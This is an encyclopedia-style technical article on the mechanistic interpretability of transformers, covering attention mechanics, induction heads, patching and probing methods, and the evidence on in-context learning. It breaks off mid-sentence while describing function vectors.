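# Mechanistic interpretability of transformers: induction heads, sparse autoencoders and monosemantic features

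## Transformers and the aims of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to determine, from a neural network's weights and internal activity, which computations produce its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets its constants, called weights or parameters. Engineers design this process but do not choose the weights, and a large model has billions of them, all unlabeled. A developer can therefore know a good deal about a model's behavior while knowing very little about how the model produces it. Ordinary testing does not close this gap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a test can show that a model has some capability, but no finite set of tests can show that it lacks one.

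The approach came from work on image networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron and weight by weight. They reported finding small algorithms in its weights, such as one that builds a curve detector from simpler line and curve detectors.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended mechanistic interpretability to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most language models since. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, compared its work to that of a programmer turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". Safety was the motivation, because developers and users kept discovering new capabilities in large models, some of them harmful, even years after training. The group hoped that a readable account of the computation might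 explain known safety problems, reveal others, and perhaps allow researchers to anticipate those of models not yet built. The first results were far from this goal, since they came from toy transformers with one or two layers and half of the usual components removed, while GPT-3 has 96 layers. Even in 2026, Barez and colleagues caution that finding and confirming a mechanism does not by itself bring reliable control over the behaviour it produces.

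### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. For example, given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this prompt to explain interpretability methods to non-experts.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in their experiments. Less common words take several tokens. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four. An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

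That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), layer $l$ updates the stream at position $i$ like this:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most accounts of this kind ignore. Layers change the stream only by addition, so its final value is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. Researchers can therefore examine each contribution to the sum separately, which makes transformers unusually convenient to analyse.

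An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. At the outset the vector at "in" contains nothing about the Eiffel Tower, and only attention can bring that information over. Each head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn the stream at every position into a query $W_Q h$, a key $W_K h$ and a value $W_V h$. To update position $t$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1, converts the results into attention weights $A_{t,s}$. The head then adds this to the stream at $t$:

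$$W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V h_s$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula has two separable halves. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and how that information affects the destination position. Heads often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, so many of them can write to different parts of the same stream without interfering with one another.

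The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit in this calculation is a neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through $\sigma$, and so arrives at a single number, its activation. The MLP then adds a fixed vector to the stream for each neuron, scaled by that activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the MLPs together hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Barez and colleagues associate them with, among other things, the recall of facts. A plausible division of labour in the example is that MLPs at the position of "Tower" add information about Paris, and attention heads later carry it to "in".

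After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position. To write a longer reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens the vector there most resembles. In one demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the stream at "Tower" in layer 20 gave "France" as the top token and "Paris" as the third. The reading is rough because middle layers don't necessarily store information in the form the output step expects. It also doesn't show whether later layers use the information it reveals.

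Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The natural logarithm gives the loss in nats. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the next token is "Paris", the loss is about 0.69 nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. Published losses are averages over many tokens, so small differences can matter. A drop of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens has risen by a factor of about 1.1.

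### Features, circuits and neurons

The activations of a layer at one position form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per entry. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the axes. The dot product of the activation vector with a direction gives the strength of that direction on the current input. A single neuron is a direction that runs along one axis.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, which might be, for example, that the text is about Paris. Researchers usually assume that the model represents each feature as a direction in activation space. On this view, an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

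Researchers use the term "feature" constantly, but its definition is not fully settled. Olah considers several definitions in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). Requiring that people can put a feature into words excludes anything a network represents that humans have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. Olah prefers to call features the independent units into which a representation breaks down, and admits that this is fuzzy. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, similarly require that a feature have no simpler independent parts. Barez and colleagues propose a standard that is easier to check, in which the feature's activity must predict the concept and changing it must change the model's behaviour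 accordingly. This standard is more useful in practice because a candidate feature can fail it.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts can be as large as whole attention heads or as small as single neurons. The best-known circuit in language models uses two attention heads, the second of which is an induction head, to continue a sequence that has occurred before. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that claims about circuits can be refuted, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

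Neurons look like natural building blocks because the function $\sigma$ acts on each one separately. This gives the neuron axes a special status (a "privileged basis") and might encourage features to line up with them. The residual stream has no such axes. If we rotated it and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the outputs would be exactly the same, so there is little reason to expect its individual dimensions to mean anything.

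A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several that seem unrelated. One polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, for example, reacts to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to interpretation because their ambiguity multiplies across connections. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Elhage and colleagues could make little sense of most MLP neurons in language models, apart from some about 5% of the way through the model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

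### Ablation, patching, probes and steering

Whatever unit a researcher picks, the evidence about it mostly comes from four techniques.

Ablation means switching off a component to see how the model's output changes. If setting a head's output to zero sharply lowers the probability of "Paris", the prediction depended on that head for this prompt. If the probability barely changes, the result is harder to interpret, since another component may do the same job or take it over. Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on interpretability software, classes ablation with zeros as out-of-distribution by construction, because it puts the network into a state that ordinary text would not produce. Some of the damage may come from that alone.

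Activation patching is less disruptive because it replaces an activation with one from another real input. Lincroft and colleagues describe it as three runs. The first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The second processes "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the first run. In their demonstration, which used slightly longer prompts, they patched in the layer-20 vector at "Tower", where the logit lens had found "France" and "Paris", and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This is much better evidence than the logit lens reading because it shows that later layers use what the vector contains.

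The direction of the swap determines what patching tests. Moving activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while moving corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) includes an example in which the two tests disagree. An attention head passes on the word "Nobel", and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. But only the neuron's output restores the behaviour by itself, so a researcher who ran just the sufficiency test would miss the rest of the circuit. Results also depend on how one corrupts the prompt and scores the output, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows for models of up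 to 6 billion parameters. Patching can establish that an activation makes a difference between two particular prompts, but not that it matters in general.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a concept. Given enough examples of text about France and text about Italy, a linear probe might learn to distinguish them using only the residual stream. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. This evidence is only correlational, which is one of the standing criticisms reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). A flexible enough probe can also learn patterns unrelated to the concept. To check for this, Barez and colleagues describe training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the original accuracy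 is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can also delete the probe's direction $w$ from the activation, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} w$, and see whether behaviour changes. This is a kind of ablation, so it can also miss the direction's role when the model has a redundant way to produce the same behaviour.

Steering means adding or scaling a direction in a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. If adding a supposed "Paris" direction makes the model bring up Paris in unrelated conversations, the direction has a causal effect on whether the model talks about Paris. But it may be only part of how the model represents Paris, and the model may not normally rely on it. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers have found a single direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but other structures that contribute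 to refusal may remain undiscovered.

All four techniques have to be applied to some unit of the network, but none of them identifies the units. Olah's 2022 essay explains this problem by extending the comparison with reverse engineering. A network's parameters correspond to a compiled program and its activations to the contents of the computer's memory. A reader cannot understand an instruction such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for, and a reverse engineer has to work out where in memory one variable stops and the next begins before asking what any of them represents. Olah suggests that finding the equivalent of variables in a network is arguably the central task of the field. Neurons, attention heads and directions in the residual stream were all candidates from the start, and much of the research since 2021 amounts to a debate over which units to use.

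## How an induction head works (2021)

Elhage and colleagues used the attention head as their unit of analysis. They removed the MLPs from their toy transformers, leaving only attention heads between the embedding and the unembedding. They then worked out what each head's weights do to actual tokens. Most of these models had a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 heads per layer, with 64 dimensions per head. In the two-layer models, they found heads that continue repeated sequences, named them induction heads, and explained from the weights how they work.

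### The two halves of a head

Without MLPs, the final residual stream is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the heads. Let $x_t$ stand for the token at position $t$, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's vocabulary entry and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out layer normalisation, the logits at position $t$ are

$$W_U W_E\, x_t + \sum_j W_U W_O^j \sum_{s \le t} A^j_{t,s}\, W_V^j h_s$$

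where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, and $h_s$ the stream that head $j$ reads at position $s$.

A head's four matrices act only in pairs. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score between two positions is $(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s) = h_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_s$, so it depends only on the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Similarly, the information that the head moves depends only on $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. In the first layer the stream is just the embedding, so multiplying in $W_E$ and $W_U$ gives tables whose rows and columns are tokens, called the head's QK circuit and OV circuit.

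| Matrix | Size in the toy models | What an entry means |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 64 × 768 | |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | |
| $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$ | 768 × 768 | |
| QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ | about 50,000 × 50,000 | how strongly one token attends to another |
| OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | about 50,000 × 50,000 | how attending to one token changes the logit of another |

Each circuit has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64, because everything has to pass through the head's 64 dimensions.

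Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all of the nonlinearity is in the attention patterns.

### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

A transformer with zero layers has only the term $W_U W_E\, x_t$. It has no information about earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". The same term is present in every larger model, where it covers what the other terms don't.

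In a one-layer model, each head adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form A … B C in which an earlier token A and the current token B together make C more likely. In "keep … in mind", a large entry in the QK circuit makes the current token "in" attend to "keep", and a large entry in the OV circuit makes attention to "keep" raise the logit of "mind". Many skip-trigrams reflect how the tokenizer splits words. For example, "Israel … K" raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset".

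This arrangement makes certain errors unavoidable. Suppose the same head also handles "keep … at bay". Its OV circuit has no access to the current token, so attending to "keep" raises both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely too. In general, it can only multiply a function of (A, B) by a function of (A, C), whereas the correct answer depends on all three tokens together. The group found many such errors by reading the weights. They did not measure how much the errors increased the loss, but suspected that the compromise was worthwhile for the model overall.

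Most heads in the one-layer models devoted much of their capacity to copying, meaning that attention to a token made the same token more likely to come next. To count these heads, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted group of tokens, perhaps all the capitalisations of one word. A positive $\lambda$ means that attending to the group raises the logits of the same group. A convenient summary is

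$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and close to 0 for a typical random matrix. By the eigenvalue test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

The eigenvalue test can be wrong. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit. The group knew such cases exist and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

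*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* claims only a limited understanding of even these models. It describes a one-layer attention-only transformer as understandable in the way a large database is, in that the algorithm is clear but nobody could hold the contents in their head.

### What a second layer adds

A head in the second layer reads a stream that already includes the first layer's outputs, so it can build on them. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. It comes in three kinds, which Demidov and Goswami (2024), in *Induction*, distinguish by the matrix that reads the earlier head's output:

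- In Q-composition, $W_Q$ reads it. The earlier head changes which keys the current position matches.
- In K-composition, $W_K$ reads it. The earlier head changes which queries a position will match.
- In V-composition, $W_V$ reads it. The attention pattern stays the same, but the later head passes on information that the earlier head had already moved.

In V-composition, two heads in sequence act like one "virtual attention head" whose pattern is the product $A^{2}A^{1}$ and whose matrix is $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$. Two previous-token heads, for instance, would together fetch information from two tokens back. Virtual heads hardly mattered in the two-layer model that the group analysed. The loss changed very little when the researchers fixed the attention patterns and removed every path through two OV matrices.

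K-composition mattered much more. The group estimated how much a second-layer head reads from a first-layer head by the size of the product of their matrices, relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The paper's plot showed a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, feeding the keys of several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. The group later announced that a software bug had distorted the plot. The corrected version still shows this connection but more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

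### The induction head, step by step

One of the group's test passages was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursley" recurs and the tokenizer splits it into " D", "urs" and "ley". A shorter example is "Mr. Dursley met Mrs. Durs", which is 11 tokens long, including a special start token at the front. The correct next token is "ley".

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "ley", it copies the identity of "urs" into the stream. It writes this to a different subspace from the one that holds "ley", so the stream at that position now encodes both that the token is "ley" and that it follows "urs".

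In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, the final "urs". Its key matrix reads the subspace where the previous-token head wrote. The score between positions $t$ and $s$ therefore includes the term

$$x_t^\top\, W_E^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E\; x_{s-1}$$

which compares the current token $x_t$ with the token just before position $s$. If the matrix in the middle gives high values when the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the earlier "ley". It skips the earlier "urs" and goes straight to the token after it, because the keys are shifted by one position. The OV circuit then copies "ley" to the output.

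To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the score is 6 for the position that follows an earlier "urs", 3 for the start token and 0 everywhere else.

| Position | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 3 | 20.1 | 0.046 |
| first "ley" | 6 | 403.4 | 0.933 |
| nine other positions | 0 each | 9.0 in total | 0.021 in total |

Suppose that full attention to "ley" would add 4 to its logit. With an attention weight of 0.933, the head adds about 3.7. If we ignore the head's small effects on other logits, this multiplies the odds of "ley" by about 42. If the rest of the model gave "ley" a probability of 5%, the head raises it to 69%, and the loss on that token falls from 3.00 to 0.38 nats.

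When the head finds no earlier match, it attends mostly to the start token. If "urs" had not occurred before, all positions except the start token would score 0, and the start token would get about two-thirds of the attention. Its value vector is small, so the head would then do very little.

This mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean or on how often "ley" follows "urs" in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported this account. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in their OV circuits, as copying requires, and in the matrix that compares the current token with previous ones. The group had first picked out these heads for their large K-composition, which doesn't by itself imply positive eigenvalues.

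### Detecting induction heads by their behaviour

Reading weights this way is much harder in larger models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined an induction head by two properties measurable on random tokens.

The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from each token to the tokens that came right after its earlier occurrences. The test input is a start token followed by a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. A perfect score is 1. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses a version of this test with a single repeat and counts a head as an induction head if its score is above 0.3.

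The copying score measures how much a head's output favors the token it attends to over the other tokens in the sample. Olsson and colleagues converted the head's output directly into logits, subtracted the mean and set negative values to zero. They then calculated the attended token's share of the remaining increase across the sample's tokens and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with the eigenvalue measures.

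A head can score highly on both without using the mechanism above. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, based on Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies back that occurrence's position. The induction head shifts the position forward by one and attends there. The 2021 toy models could not use this mechanism because they supplied positional information only to queries and keys. In such a model, positions can affect where a head attends, but the head can't move them to another token, as the online walkthrough *induction heads illustrated* points out.

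### How well the simple account holds up

Later tests support the basic account, but it is incomplete even for small models. In a comment published alongside the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a replication in two-layer attention-only models. Redwood replaced the attention patterns of individual heads with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating each head this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and the start token recovered only about 65%. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

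*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the mechanism more strictly. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. The test used a two-layer attention-only model and tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The loss was 0.160 with the induction heads intact and 0.213 when those heads received another text. The textbook mechanism recovered only 35% of this difference. Its parts did better when tested separately: 90% for values that come only from the token's embedding, 79% for keys that come only from the previous-token head, and 51% for queries that come only from the embedding.

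Most of what was missing was fairly mundane. Other first-layer heads transform the current token in predictable ways, and the induction heads use the results. The induction heads also match on more than one token, so a repeated " D" before "urs" strengthens the match. Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. With these additions, the account recovered 86%, and a looser version recovered 91%. The 2021 description therefore identifies a real pathway, but induction heads combine it with several others.

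Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found the same in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they split its attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary". At the final "Mary", features for that name matched a "token after *Mary*" feature at "Sue", as expected from the 2021 mechanism. Independently, features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other at the two positions. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, removing the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads was enough to stop the model from repeating "Sally".

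Ablations in other models also suggest that induction depends on previous-token heads, though the evidence is thin. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight such heads from Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, cut its accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 4.40%. Pythia's accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing random heads also did considerable damage.

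### Why one layer is not enough

Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models. This is because the attention score between two positions in a single layer depends only on the positions and their tokens. The head in the example would have to attend to "ley" because "urs" comes before it, but the key at "ley" doesn't depend on the preceding token. A one-layer head can attend to the earlier "urs", but that position has no information about the next token. The head can also learn that "ley" often follows "urs" and copy "ley" in familiar names, but this doesn't work for random tokens. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key also included the previous token's key, one layer was enough for induction heads to form.

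Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the argument into a theorem. Their task is to output, for every token in a sequence of length $n$, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a special symbol if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision solves this exactly for all sequences over a three-symbol alphabet, then

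$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

The product of the three must therefore grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. The theorem holds for any token embedding, any positional encoding and any function of the output at each position, so adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't help.

The proof uses a communication game. Alice has $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them, but only Alice can send a message, so she has to send at least $k$ bits to be sure of including the right one. Bob places a marker before each of Alice's bits, "?" before the one he wants and 0 before the others, and ends the sequence with another "?". The correct induction output is then the bit he wants. In a one-layer transformer, the keys and values of Alice's tokens don't depend on the markers next to them. Alice can therefore summarise her tokens' contribution to each head's weighted average in roughly $mp$ bits, and Bob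 can add the contribution of his own. If the transformer solves the task, a message of roughly $hmp$ bits gives Bob his answer, so $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$, which is $(n-1)/2$.

By contrast, two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions and about $\log n$ bits of precision, if the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this result to induction that matches any fixed number of preceding tokens. Two layers with one head each are still enough, with MLPs and layer normalisation.

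The lower bound doesn't rule out an exact one-layer solution at the size of the 2021 toy models. They had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens, and 12 × 768 is 9,216, which exceeds the context length even before counting precision. The theorem shows that such solutions scale badly, but the evidence that training doesn't find them comes from experiments. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), for example, trained one-layer models failed a simple task of this kind. Two-layer models learned it at the same time as their first-layer heads became previous-token heads and their second-layer heads became induction heads.

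### What the framework leaves out

The largest omission is the MLP layers. An attention-only model expands easily into a sum of paths because, once the attention patterns are fixed, the rest is matrix multiplication. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, so its input and output matrices can't be multiplied into a single table of tokens. Elhage and colleagues could still write the input to a first-layer neuron as a sum of contributions from tokens and heads. To go further, they needed neurons with recognisable meanings, which superposition seemed to make rare. They estimated that their methods could explain less than a third of a normal transformer's parameters, since many heads also interact with MLPs.

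"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" left out MLPs and treated its other simplifications, such as ignoring biases and layer normalisation, as minor. Because of the gap left by the MLPs, Olsson and colleagues still could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs in 2022. For large models, they had to rely mainly on correlations to argue that induction heads might account for most in-context learning.

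## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning (2022–2026)

In-context learning is a model's use of material earlier in the prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in transformers of every size. The proposal was bold because the induction heads that researchers understood copied exact tokens, while large models could learn a translation or classification task from a few examples. The group therefore hypothesised a looser, "fuzzy" version of the mechanism. While a strict induction head completes A B … A with B, a fuzzy one would find an earlier token that resembles A and predict something similar to whatever followed it.

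Later experiments support the proposal that induction heads explain copying and much of the drop in loss over the course of a text. But the experiments are mostly evidence against induction heads explaining how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, at least in models with more than about a billion parameters.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss early and late in a text. Their score, written so that higher is better, is

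$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token. They analysed 34 transformers over the course of training, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which for large models was only 1–2% of the way through training. It then stayed almost constant. At 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

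Induction heads formed in the same window, where the training loss had a visible bump, the only place the curve was not convex. The group called this a phase change. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

The predictions also changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

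### Six arguments and their grades

The coincidence in time was one of six arguments, and Olsson and colleagues graded the strength of each. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads provide the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
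| A change of architecture shifts both together | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces the score | strong, causal | medium, causal | no ablations |
| Some induction heads do more than copy | | | plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help in-context learning | weak, mechanistic | | |
| Small and large models look alike on every measure | | | analogy |

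The overall grades for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute at least something to in-context learning, were strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones.

The change of architecture was an attempt to go beyond coincidence. Olsson and colleagues removed the need for a previous-token head by letting each head $h$ mix every key with the one before it, which they called smeared keys:

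$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Training sets $\alpha^h$, and $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function, which keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If induction heads cause the jump, smeared keys should make it come earlier and should produce it even in one-layer models. Both predictions were correct. The group still considered this weak evidence about large models, where induction might be the minimal mechanism for the jump but other mechanisms might also contribute.

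Ablation provided the best evidence. The group ran more than 50,000 head ablations, and in small attention-only models almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Models with MLPs are harder to interpret, since attention and MLP layers could produce in-context learning jointly. The group did not ablate its full-scale models, because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

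Oddly, removing most of the other heads raised the score, probably because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. Damaging its general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute, so a worse language model can have a higher score.

Individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model provided the evidence that induction heads can be fuzzy. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in the earlier versions whose translation should come next, even where the word order differed. On random tokens it acted as an induction head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20. The group suspected that later layers process its output further. Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a colour with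 an animal or a fruit. From the colon, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions in earlier lines, compared with about 25% for a head that ignored the four types. These heads show that fuzzy induction exists, but a few hand-picked examples are little evidence of how much in-context learning depends on it.

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models rested on correlation and on extrapolation from small models. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested an alternative. The phase change might be when a model first learns to compose attention heads across layers. Induction heads would then appear alongside many other mechanisms, which could matter more in large models. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, so two events that looked simultaneous might not have been.

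Another reason for doubt is that the score is unlikely to be a good measure of the ability to learn tasks from examples. That ability grows with model size, but after the phase change the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter one. Large models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

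In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the kind of experiment missing in 2022. They ranked the heads of two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with average values. They then tested few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and a new case to solve.

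In one task, the examples were four-letter sequences with the label "Foo" if two letters alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. Guessing would be right half the time. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

| | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Without the top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Without a random 1% of heads | 85.9% | 86.9% |
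| Without the top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Without a random 3% of heads | 79.7% | 84.1% |

The effect also appeared in ordinary language tasks, though less uniformly. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B (about ten of its 1,024 heads) cut the benefit of ten examples by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. In sentiment analysis, the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate speech detection was an exception, as removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random ones.

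To check that these heads contributed through induction, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of the same kind as the current one. In the letter tasks, these were labels, newlines and colons. Blocking this pattern in 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern often lowered accuracy more than removing the heads did.

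This is strong evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter in models of this size, but weaker evidence that induction is the reason. Blocking a head's attention to earlier labels would disable any mechanism that reads them, not just induction. Crosbie and Shutova also note that their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms are equally important.

### Function vectors

Copying can't produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. If the examples are "France: Paris" and "Italy: Rome", and the last line is "Japan:", the model has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then retrieve "Tokyo" from its weights. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a representation of the task in tasks like this.

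They first ran a model on many prompts for one task $t$ and averaged the output of each head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task. In these spoiled prompts, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average from the good prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The heads with the largest effect across tasks form a set $\mathcal{A}$, which had ten members in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

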